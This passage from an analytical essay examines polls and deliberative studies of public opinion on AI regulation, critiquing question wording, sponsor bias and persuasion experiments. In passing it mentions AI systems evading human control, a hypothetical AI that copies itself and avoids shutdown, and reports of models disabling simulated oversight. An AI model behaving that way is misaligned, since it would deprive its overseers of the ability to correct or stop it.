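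The institute also used agree-or-disagree statements, with no reversed versions. In response to one, 82% agreed that AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them. Subtracting the full 12 points for acquiescence would still leave 70%, so acquiescence is unlikely to account for the majority. The greater problem is that respondents had nothing to compare the statement with. When the same people were offered standards as an alternative, 21% supported a similar rule, though that rule would have stopped systems well short of human intelligence. Another statement, with 84% agreement, combined the claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI with the demand that Congress address it, so it is unclear how many people agreed with only one part.

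### The missing counterarguments

The institute says its central questions presented regulation along with the counterargument, but the published wording does not support this for the three pairings in the table. The description of the standards mentions preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control but no cost, and the description of no regulation mentions no benefit, such as faster innovation.

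Other questions in the survey did include the critics' case, and most of them produced smaller majorities.

| Policy, with arguments from both sides | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Government safety testing of AI models | 59% | 23% |
| A formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 26% |

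Support was lowest in the question on shared standards, where opponents warned that China would go on developing AI without restrictions. The questions cover different policies, so the table does not isolate the effect of hearing objections. It does show that majorities supported oversight even after hearing them, which is better evidence of support than the 78% to 8% result.

Question order may have raised some of the other figures. For example, 56% of respondents said they were more concerned than excited about AI, but if they saw the questions in the published order, they had already answered 13 questions about AI, most of which mentioned dangers or safety.

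The institute also points to a 2023 check in which YouGov asked a different sample some of the institute's questions and got similar results. This is reassuring about the panel, but it cannot show whether the wording was fair, because YouGov used the same wording.

The AI Policy Institute wrote the questionnaire and reviewed it internally, and its polls are useful to people who want AI legislation. Its *New Polling* (2026), on a January survey in contested House districts, quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who called the results "our polling" and concluded that "we need AI legislation now". That interest is a reason for caution when reading the institute's summaries. The institute does deserve some credit for openness, because it published all three pairings when one would have been enough for a headline, and it says on its website that the size of the majority depends on the question.

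### Data centers with conditions attached

The survey contains a cleaner test of how much the alternative matters. Two of the institute's questions included the same option, under which "new data centers would not be allowed" in the respondent's community, and differed only in the alternative. When the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to keep data centers out and 21% chose the alternative. When it was data centers whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails, support for keeping them out was 19 points lower, at 38%, and 47% chose the alternative.

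The AI Policy Institute's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) overstates support for a regulated local data center. It says that the facility draws "majority support", but the figure was 47%. It also says that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a local data center with guardrails. Those figures come from a different question, in which both options allowed the data center to be built, so people who wanted none could only choose the option they disliked less or say they were not sure. When respondents could reject the data center altogether, Democrats split evenly, at 44% each way, and 54% of Republicans accepted the regulated version.

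The institute calls the policy a "ban", but respondents read that data centers would not be "allowed". In Rugg's experiment, more people were willing to refuse permission for something than to forbid it, so the 57% may overstate how many would vote for something called a ban.

Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democratic campaigns, ran a similar comparison for the climate coalition America Is All In. Its *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) reports that 47% opposed a nearby data center running mainly on fossil fuels and 28% opposed one running mainly on clean energy, another 19-point drop. The institute, which studies AI rules, found that AI rules soften the opposition, while the climate coalition's pollster found that clean energy does.

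Both results may be accurate. Many people who object to a data center would probably object less if they got something in return, and each pollster offered the concession that its sponsor cared about. Neither result shows which concession matters most, because nobody asked the same people to choose between them.

### The dispute over Blue Rose Research

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat. *Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors policies to speed up innovation, criticizes the report's question wording and calls it a Democratic messaging document. Some of ITIF's charges hold up better than others when checked.

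ITIF's strongest criticism is that Blue Rose offered false choices. Blue Rose asked which of two government priorities was more important. One was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits what tech companies can earn. The other was to give tech companies incentives to innovate and outcompete other countries, even if the companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Respondents favored helping workers by 58% to 20%, with 22% not sure.

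Both options name a drawback, unlike those in the AI Policy Institute's main pairings. But the drawbacks are lopsided, because one policy hurts companies and the other hurts workers. Someone who wants both fast innovation and generous retraining has no option to choose. A fairer question would have given each option the drawback its opponents usually name, such as slower wage growth for limits on profits. The 58% result therefore shows that people put workers ahead of tech profits when they have to choose, which few would have doubted, but it is weak evidence of their views on AI policy.

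ITIF also says that Blue Rose primed respondents with the idea that the economy is "rigged" before measuring their views. The notes in Blue Rose's report count against this. Blue Rose asked whether America is rigged for the elite in December 2025, and asked its AI questions in separate surveys in January and March 2026. The passage ITIF objects to, about new technology stacking the deck further, comes from the report's summary for readers. The December question also offered the opposite view, that things are "mostly fair for everyone", and 64% chose "rigged" while 26% chose "fair". Blue Rose does not give the order of questions within each survey, so some priming is possible, but ITIF has no evidence of it.

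Blue Rose's central claim is that voters connect AI with affordability, but it surveyed voters separately in December and March and did not report both sets of answers for the same people. It therefore did not show that anyone who felt financially squeezed in December was also worried about AI in March. ITIF is right that the report conflates general anxiety about prices with opinions about technology.

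The charge of selective reporting is partly fair. ITIF complains that the report buries an even split on AI's future, 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic, and leads with the 69% who thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both results are on the same slide, which also includes one that ITIF leaves out. When Blue Rose asked about the long-term impact of AI "on society as a whole", 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. ITIF chose the more favorable of the two optimism questions and called the result "actual public sentiment".

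Blue Rose misreported the 69% in the summary of its data center research, which says that nearly seven in ten believe AI's rise will be mostly harmful for society. The question was about what would happen if AI became more intelligent than humans, a condition the summary omits.

ITIF's last criticism is of a sample political advertisement in the report. The advertisement says AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF says this claim has no credible basis, and Blue Rose gives no source for it. The accompanying slide sums up experiments on more than a thousand videos and ranks topics by how much they raise support for Democrats. This is strong evidence that the firm is looking for effective campaign messages, but it does not by itself make the answers to the opinion questions wrong.

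Both organizations had something to gain. Blue Rose's work helps Democrats choose their messages, and ITIF argues that automation raises living standards and ends its critique by recommending its own program for displaced workers. The useful evidence is the wording of the questions, which anyone can read.

*Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, a later policy paper from the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, reports that 58% of voters "agree" that helping displaced workers should be the government's top priority. Those voters had said only that helping displaced workers was more important than one other option, which the paper leaves out.

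### What people take "AI" to mean

Respondents can also read identical words differently. In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a post in an online newsletter, Second Raven describes surveying 500 American adults, matched to the census, on 30 October 2025. Half agreed with an Ipsos statement that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 20% disagreed. To find out what people have in mind when pollsters ask about AI, an AI interviewer then asked respondents what they had been picturing.

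Most people thought of tools such as ChatGPT, but others thought of fitness trackers, search engines or something futuristic. The more important difference was between people who considered only effects on individuals and the 36% who also considered effects on society, including jobs and privacy.

| What respondents considered | More benefits than drawbacks | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on individuals only | 62% | 10% |
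| Effects on society as well | 31% | 39% |

Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about "entirely" determined their answers, but its design cannot show that. The study did not randomly assign people to think about society, and those who already distrusted AI may have been more likely to bring up jobs and surveillance. The interviewer also asked people what they had been thinking about only after they had answered, so some may have been justifying their answers. An experiment would ask a random half of respondents about AI "in your own life" and the other half about AI "in society as a whole", then compare the results.

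There are other reasons for caution. Second Raven says it was replicating the Ipsos poll, but it reports that 20% of its own sample thought the drawbacks were greater, compared with 41% of Ipsos's respondents. The post does not name its authors, the panel that supplied the respondents, or the method used to sort their explanations. The group that considered society had only about 180 people, so its margin of error would be about 7 points even in a random sample. Second Raven also recommends AI interviews as the remedy for the problem it describes, so it has an interest in finding that ordinary surveys fail.

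The gap between the two groups is too large to be due to chance, and the basic point is plausible, so the study justifies a proper experiment. It is much weaker evidence for its further suggestion that experts and the public disagree about AI because they are thinking about different things. Second Raven interviewed no experts, and Pew found one of the widest gaps between experts and the public when it asked both about the same effect, how AI changes the way people do their jobs.

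### A randomized study in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025 about what they want from AI policy. Their main result comes from a conjoint experiment rather than agree-or-disagree questions. Respondents chose between two proposals whose features varied at random, and the pattern of choices shows how much each feature matters.

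The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms made them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Respondents made nine choices, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. They read a short account of benefits and risks before each set of three, and the sets appeared in random order.

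People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so people could not choose between safety and innovation. In the other 57%, the gap works out to about 21 points (12/0.57), meaning people chose safety over innovation roughly 60% of the time.

That is a clear majority but well below the eight in ten who told Fox News they preferred careful development to rapid development. Fox interviewed only American voters, and the preference for safety was weaker in India than in the United States. The seven-country study also gave people other features to weigh at the same time, as real proposals do, and used neutral labels of similar length.

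The gaps on the other two features were about a quarter as large and varied by country. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments to firms as rule-makers, while Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Chinese respondents favored national rules, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries favored international ones. A claim that "the world" wants international regulation of AI would therefore not hold for China or the United States, the two leading AI powers. In China, even the preference for safety was not statistically significant.

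Left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences, although the researchers had predicted that left-leaning people would favor government control more. People who saw AI as risky favored safety more strongly. Respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favored it less strongly.

Lundgren and Tallberg also report that citizens in all seven countries "strongly support" regulating AI. This finding is less secure than the results on choices between proposals because it comes from a single question about how far people agreed that AI "requires regulation", with no reversed version. If people in some countries are more inclined to agree with statements, that could partly explain the ranking of countries. The experiment cannot show whether people want regulation at all, because every proposal was a form of regulation and nobody could choose to have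 none. The proposals also stated no costs, so the study does not show how much growth or convenience people would give up for safety.

### Checking an agreement figure

Anyone who meets a claim such as "82% agree" can look up the questionnaire and check a few things:

- **Format.** If people only agreed or disagreed with one statement, look for a reversed version. Without one, allow for an inflation of 5 to 12 points, more for an obscure subject.
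- **Alternatives.** See what else people could choose, and whether the list included the compromise that many of them would probably prefer.
- **Costs.** Check that each option came with the drawback its opponents stress.
- **Uncertainty.** See whether people could say they were not sure, and how many did.
- **Order.** Look at the questions that came before, especially any that described dangers or benefits.
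- **Summary.** Compare the headline with the wording, including the verb and any "if" or "until".
- **Repetition.** Look for a similar result from a pollster with a different sponsor and different wording.

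## Opinion after people hear arguments on both sides

Few polls tell people what a policy's critics say, so support may disappear once people hear an objection. Some researchers brief respondents and show them arguments for and against the policy before asking their opinion. Agreement that remains afterward is harder to dismiss as a product of the question's wording or a guess made on the spot.

### Ten arguments and a verdict

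Steven Kull directs the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which has surveyed Americans about AI in this way since 2024. Its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the full questionnaire that 1,202 adults answered between 30 July and 7 August 2025. The questionnaire took about 20 minutes.

Respondents first read a briefing, which said that AI could detect tumors earlier than doctors can and add trillions of dollars to the world economy, and that AI programs had given wrong information and treated some groups unfairly. They also read that some experts fear systems that humans could not control, while others consider those fears exaggerated.

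Respondents next considered the first proposal, which would require AI programs that help make decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage, to pass tests before general use. They read five arguments for it and five against, in alternation, and rated how convincing each one was. They then read the proposal again and scored it from 0 ("not at all acceptable") to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable". Finally, they chose whether to favor or oppose it.

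Among the opposing arguments, 60% of respondents found it convincing that too much caution would hurt innovation, and 69% that federal officials could insert their own bias into the tests. Between 77% and 84% found each of the supporting arguments convincing. After hearing both sides, 79% favored the tests and 20% opposed them.

The Program for Public Consultation's press release *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports similar majorities for four other domestic proposals and a weapons treaty, and compares them with a March 2024 survey. The group's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) adds a national survey of 2,509 adults from February 2026.

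| Proposal | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before AI makes important decisions about people | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Disclosure to the government of how such AI was trained | 72% | 74% | – |
| Labels on deepfakes (realistic AI fakes) shown in public | 83% | 80% | 86% |
| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 82% |
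| Treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 81% | 74% | 79% |

At least 43% of respondents in 2025 must have found both the first argument for testing and the first argument against it convincing. Some of them probably saw merit in both, but others may call any reasonable-sounding argument convincing. That habit would raise the ratings of both sides, so comparing the two sides is more informative than looking at either side's ratings alone. Every argument for testing did better than every argument against it.

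Some of the 79% support was weak. Only 70% of respondents scored the tests above 5, so about 9 points of the majority came from people who found them no better than tolerable. Support was lower among independents (63%) than among Republicans (84%) or Democrats (81%). The sample came from opt-in panels, including Cint, and the program removed people who failed attention checks or claimed in an honesty question to have won an Olympic gold medal that week.

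The debate was somewhat uneven. One supporting argument described a fraud-detection program that wrongly accused thousands of people, some of whom lost their homes. The opposing arguments were mostly general claims about markets and bureaucracy, and one conceded that new technology brings "some hiccups". Respondents also saw no arguments for or against the audits, so the 78% support for them was not tested against objections.

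None of the 2025 proposals concerned a pause or superintelligence. The survey is good evidence that Americans support testing and labeling after hearing objections, but it doesn't show what they think of the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute wants, which has different drawbacks and critics.

The program did not ask respondents for their opinions before presenting the arguments, so the 2025 survey alone cannot show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. The 2026 survey provides a rough comparison because it apparently left the paired arguments out. Some of its results were higher than those of 2025 and some were lower, by at most 6 points. The arguments therefore seem to have made little difference on these proposals, although news in the half year between the surveys may also have shifted opinion. Withholding the arguments from a random half of one sample would test their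 effect directly.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that the questions in the 2026 series, on AI and other topics, had won support from both parties in earlier surveys. The program surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. In nearly all of those places, every AI proposal won at least two thirds of both Democrats and Republicans. Kull calls the agreement striking and says that ordinary Americans have far more common ground than Congress does. That holds for the policies surveyed, but because the program chose policies that already had support from both parties, the results are weak evidence of how often Americans agree in general.

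### Polls that ask twice

A deliberative poll directly measures changes in opinion. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to estimate what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Organizers survey a representative sample, give participants a balanced briefing, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

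*DeliberationBench* (2026), a paper on how AI models influence their users' views, summarizes the research on deliberation by Fishkin and others. Participants learn measurably, and their average opinion often shifts substantially. Deliberation can also bring political opponents closer together on complex policy questions, but not on symbolic issues that are mainly about identity.

Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has applied the method to AI several times. The lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes a forum for Meta on how chatbots should behave, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In November 2025, another forum brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using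 them in medicine and finance. During deliberation they became open to those uses if users had safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. The announcement gives no percentages, so it is unclear how many participants changed their minds.

A stricter design adds a control group, whose members answer the same questions but do not deliberate. If support for a rule rises by 12 points among participants and by 4 points in the control group, deliberation probably accounts for about 8. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes such a poll from October 2025 on the rules in Colorado's AI act, which covers the same sort of decision-making programs as the Maryland survey. The poll had 202 participants and 273 controls from across the country, plus 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado.

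These samples are small. If opinion is evenly split and the samples are random, the final answers of the two national groups would have to differ by about 9 percentage points to rule out chance, and those of the Colorado groups by about 18. Following the same people over time makes the estimates somewhat more precise, but polls of this size can still detect only large effects. People who agree to spend hours discussing regulation may also differ from those who decline.

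### An audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports exact figures for a much shorter exposure to the arguments. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The talk lasted 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then spent about 35 minutes asking Soares questions and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

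Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the two authors report as a rise from 50% to 70%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. The median overstates the change because a few people moving to the next range can shift it by 20 points. It also overstated the change between the last two AI Impacts surveys.

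| How much people said they had known | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew least changed their opinions most, which could reflect learning or persuasion. The share who felt very or completely confident in their answer also rose, from 17% to 28%. Kestin and Soares interpret this as people updating their beliefs, but successful persuasion would have the same effect. The fall among experts comes from two of the ten people who described themselves as experts, and the study rightly calls the evidence weak.

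There was no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and nobody on stage argued the opposite case at length, although Kestin raised objections. Attendees rated their prior knowledge only after the event, which might have changed newcomers' idea of what "a great deal" means. Soares also co-wrote the study, and some people may have felt pressure to give higher numbers after the talk, even anonymously.

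Among the study's participants, agreement with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction rose from 93% to 96% after they heard the speakers. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. Although the surveys are from different years, the choice of participants evidently affected agreement far more than the speakers' arguments did.

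### Two groups that argued for weeks

Newcomers at a lecture may be easier to persuade than people who already know the arguments. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether two informed groups could persuade each other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it had 169 participants, some experts on particular dangers and others superforecasters.

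*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts, describes its stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions online with others of the same type, such as superforecasters with other superforecasters, and could revise their answers. Finally, each group read other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise again. The organizers rewarded accuracy and, on some questions, correct predictions of what other participants would say. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

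Experts and superforecasters did not converge in their estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains the hope that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a more concentrated version that the institute ran in April and May 2023. Over eight weeks, 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI read, discussed the subject online and held video calls. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven worried participants were all domain experts, recruited through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The median time spent was 80 hours for skeptics and 31 hours for worried participants.

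| Median forecast | Worried | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI exceeds humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

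The gap narrowed by about 5 percentage points, or a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group changed its forecasts. Many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their forecasts.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the rest of the disagreement, because the institute found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well. One reader of the results objected, fairly, that the skeptics' summary left out the first point on the worried group's list, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. But that omission seems too small to explain a difference of more than a hundredfold.

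The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 should change their estimates the most. In an invented example, a worried expert puts the risk at 20% and a skeptic at 1%, and both consider whether testers will find an AI system that can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

| | Chance of such a finding | Risk if found | Risk if not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 50% | 30% | 10% |
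| Skeptic | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

Each person's present estimate is the average of their two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. For the skeptic, that is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. If testers find nothing, the gap between the two people's estimates shrinks from 19 points to 9.5. If they find such a system, both people become more worried, but the gap widens to 24.5 points.

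The institute expected the real cruxes to narrow the disagreement much less, with one of the best closing about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5%. Most of the disagreement concerned matters nobody will observe by 2030, such as how society would respond to danger and whether an advanced AI would find it hard to kill everyone. The groups also started from different assumptions. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the worried group reasoned from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

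The same 22 people can therefore be cited as evidence for opposite claims about consensus. Both groups expected AI to surpass humans in most economically relevant fields this century, and gave fairly similar odds of severe harm within a thousand years, including population collapse and widespread misery as well as extinction. They disagreed about existential catastrophe by 2100. The claim that "experts and forecasters agree AI is dangerous" is true of them if it gives no date, but false if it refers to existential catastrophe by 2100.

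Some readers thought the result counted against the worried group. One reasoned that if an argument fails to move smart people with good forecasting records, it is probably too weak to overcome the usual unreliability of long chains of reasoning about the future. That would be more convincing if superforecasters had a better record on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 tournament questions that had an answer by mid-2025. But its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. This doesn't show that the worried group was right about extinction, but it weakens the case for deferring to the skeptics because of their record.

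In other fields, too, opponents who work together often end up little closer in their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists who had done so whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but many came away with a more precise idea of where it held.

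The disagreement over AI does not seem to be mainly moral. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzed the arguments of prominent optimists and pessimists on the Lex Fridman podcast and found that they differed mostly about causes and predictions, which evidence could in principle settle. The skeptics in the 2023 project said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory, and researchers have since reported models that disabled simulated oversight. The project's forecasts are now more than three years old, so they record past opinion rather than current opinion. They still show that people can study the opposing case for weeks, understand it fairly well and reject it, so persistent disagreement does not prove that one side is uninformed.

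The project cannot show how common such disagreement is among experts, because the organizers recruited people for disagreeing.

### Telling people that scientists agree

Arguments influence opinion, and so does news of what other people think. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments by researchers at Maryland, Texas Tech and Stony Brook universities. They preregistered both, filing their plans before collecting the data.

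The experiments drew on the "gateway belief model". According to this model, telling people that scientists agree raises their estimate of how much agreement exists. The higher estimate then changes their own beliefs and feelings, which change what they support. In both experiments, the researchers found that messages about scientific consensus made people perceive more agreement. This led to more favorable beliefs and more hope, which increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness.

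The messages worked more through beliefs among people who doubted that scientists work together effectively, and more through hope among people who thought they do.

An indirect effect of this kind shows one way a message can influence support, but not that the message changed overall support by much. Researchers can randomize who sees a message but not who comes to perceive a consensus, so they partly assume the order of the later steps. The messages were also about beneficial AI. A message that scientists agree AI could cause extinction would presumably work through fear more than hope, and its effects might differ.

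Claiming that a consensus exists can help create it, which complicates polling. If a campaign tells voters that experts want a ban, and more voters then back one, the campaign can report that both groups agree, even though some of the voters were only repeating what they had heard about the experts.

A campaign that reports specialists' views accurately gives voters useful information. A vague or false claim about those views does harm because public support then appears to confirm it. Pollsters can reduce the problem by asking about a policy before they mention experts, or by mentioning experts to only half the sample. The Maryland briefing instead told respondents that experts disagreed about loss of control, without saying how many were on each side.

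### Who sets the agenda

Organizers can influence the result through the briefing, especially when participants are new to the subject. Even an accurate briefing can steer people by what it leaves out. The Maryland respondents could accept or reject six regulations but could not ask for stronger ones. Stanford's forum on AI agents, in which Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part, asked how companies should develop and deploy agents. A participant who thought nobody should build such agents yet would have had little chance to get that view into the results.

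Organizers usually defend their briefings by pointing to outside review. Experts from each side checked the Maryland arguments, and nonprofit groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked Stanford's briefing for balance. This is a good defense of the briefings' accuracy. Ordinary poll questions also brief people, in a few words and usually with less scrutiny. But reviewers who check a briefing for balance do not decide which policies it covers. A stronger test would have opposing groups each write a briefing, then randomly assign participants to read one of the two. If a majority backed a policy whichever briefing they read, its critics could hardly attribute the support to the briefing.

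In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a post in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell makes the same complaint about AI companies. He cites OpenAI's invitation to design a "democratic process" for setting rules for AI. The invitation covered how AI should treat public figures and disputed views, but not who decides when to release a new model or who gets the money. OpenAI also said the results would not be binding, at least for now.

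Farrell's main objection, developed with fellow political scientist Hahrie Han, is that a random sample can give information about the country it resembles, but nobody has authorized its members to act for anyone else, and they answer to no one afterwards. A government or company can ignore conclusions it dislikes. Farrell and Han also argue that people form political views in parties, churches, unions and movements, where they have interests at stake and must keep bargaining with the same opponents, and not by weighing arguments alone. In one of their cases, American doctors, patients and donor families took a decade to agree on a formula for allocating donated kidneys, and most of them could accept the result.

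Defenders of deliberation can reply that they are measuring opinion, and that a measurement should provide information. Farrell and Han accept that occasional deliberation can supplement ordinary politics. Their objection is strongest when a company presents a forum as public consent to its products, and much weaker when a researcher uses one to test whether people still support a rule after hearing its critics.

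A second reply is that loyalty to a party or movement can also keep people from considering a policy on its merits. Deliberation takes place partly outside those loyalties, which may be why it sometimes brings opponents closer. But this limits what its results can predict, because the Maryland arguments name no party or politician, and voters in a real campaign would soon learn which leaders opposed the tests. Republicans and Democrats supported the tests almost equally in the survey, but their views might diverge if one party's leaders came out against them.

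## Explaining disagreement by manipulation: the critique from political theory

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, skeptics and worried experts studied one another's arguments for weeks and still disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe. Many people explain such disagreements by manipulation, claiming that a small, powerful group has deceived the other side into its view. Critics of the AI industry often suspect that its money keeps the public calm, while David Sacks, an investor who advised President Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Philosophers and political theorists have argued about manipulation explanations for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

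### The argument in steps

In its simplest form, the argument runs:

1. Everyone who understands the matter agrees.
2. Some people do not agree.
3. So a small group must have misled them.

Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2, which imply only that the dissenters do not understand the matter. People can fail to understand something because it is difficult or because they trusted a source that was honestly mistaken. The argument also needs the premise that people recognize the truth when they hear it unless someone interferes.

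Julian Müller (2023), in *An Epistemic Account of Populism*, treats that premise as part of the core of populist thinking. He reconstructs populism from four principles: that there is an objective common good, that ordinary people can reliably tell true political claims from false ones, that they want the common good, and that lasting disagreement must come from the corruption of an elite (the "corruption theory of disagreement").

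The fourth principle follows from the others. If ordinary people can easily see which policy is right, then explaining it should persuade anyone who listens, and honest disagreement should soon end. In Müller's account, a populist would then reason that an informed and honest government would know the right policy and enact it. Since the government is well informed but has not enacted it, the populist concludes that it must be dishonest or too corrupted to see the truth. The populist condemns the media on similar grounds for not recommending the policy. Müller presents this as an idealized system of belief, more consistent than what actual voters think.

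Step 1 of the simple argument, that everyone who understands agrees, can't be tested unless understanding is defined separately from agreement. If a campaigner treats every doubter as someone who has not understood, step 1 becomes true by definition and no survey could refute it. With a separate definition, the evidence on AI extinction counts against step 1. The skeptics in the 2023 project understood the worried side's case well enough to summarize it, and still rejected it. Field's survey found that the least worried experts tended to know the least about safety research, but there were many exceptions.

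### The majority that no vote can refute

Jan-Werner Müller (2017), in *The Trump Era*, defines populists as politicians who claim that they alone represent the "real people". Criticizing elites is a normal part of democracy and does not make someone a populist in this sense. Nobody can count the "real people", so a politician who claims to speak for them can dismiss any unfavorable election or poll by saying that the "silent majority" has not spoken yet or has been prevented from speaking.

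His later essay on conspiracy thinking (Public Seminar, 2022) gives examples from left and right. After losing Hungary's 2002 election, Viktor Orbán said that "the nation cannot be in opposition". Andrés Manuel López Obrador called the right's victory in Mexico's 2006 presidential election "morally impossible". After Trump lost in 2020, his supporters responded to each debunking of a fraud claim with another claim that explained it away. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Populism and Conspiracy Theory*, conspiracy theories appear in many populist movements but not all of them.

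Jan-Werner Müller accepts that an electoral system can be unfair, and mentions campaign finance and obstacles to voting. He objects to people who infer unfairness from the fact that they lost.

The same distinction applies to polls about AI. A campaigner for a ban could cite the 64% who wanted superhuman AI to wait, and blame industry propaganda for the fact that only 21% chose a temporary ban over safety standards. An opponent could accept the 21% figure and blame alarmist media for the 64%. Either could dismiss any unfavorable poll this way. By contrast, a survey experiment can test an objection to a question's wording.

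### Error without a deceiver

The philosopher Karl Popper (1960), in *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance*, criticized the missing premise, which he called the doctrine that truth is manifest. He traced it to Francis Bacon and René Descartes, who taught that people could find the truth for themselves if they used their senses or reason properly. Anyone who believes this has to explain why people are ever wrong, and one answer is that some powerful group has filled their minds with falsehood. Popper called this answer the "conspiracy theory of ignorance". Protestants had blamed the Roman Church, eighteenth-century writers had blamed priests, and Marxists blamed the capitalist press.

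The poet John Milton asked who ever knew truth to lose "in a free and open encounter". Someone who shares his confidence and then sees truth lose has to conclude that the encounter was not free. Popper answered that truth is hard to find and easy to lose, and that false beliefs can last for thousands of years with or without a conspiracy, as many examples from the history of medicine show. He also thought that this confidence in truth had done great good by inspiring modern science and the fight against censorship, and he allowed that the conspiracy explanation might sometimes contain "a grain of truth".

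In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper argued that social outcomes are rarely what anyone intended. Conspiracies happen, but few succeed, because other people react in ways the plotters did not foresee. In his example, someone who wants to buy a house in a district does not want prices there to rise, but helps raise them by entering the market. An investigator who asked only who benefits from higher prices would wrongly suspect the sellers.

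Something similar may have happened with AI. In *AI populism's warning shots*, the journalist Jasmine Sun (2026) describes a video by Senator Bernie Sanders that consists largely of clips of AI executives talking about lost jobs and AI systems that escape control. Sun thinks the industry had been speaking mainly to investors and recruits. If the clips made voters hostile to AI, the executives contributed to that, but they can hardly have intended it.

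Popper's argument means that the evidence for a plot has to include more than an outcome that suits somebody. It does not rule out any particular plot, and some plots succeed. The Allies, for example, deceived Germany about where they would land in 1944.

### Rosen's missing mechanism

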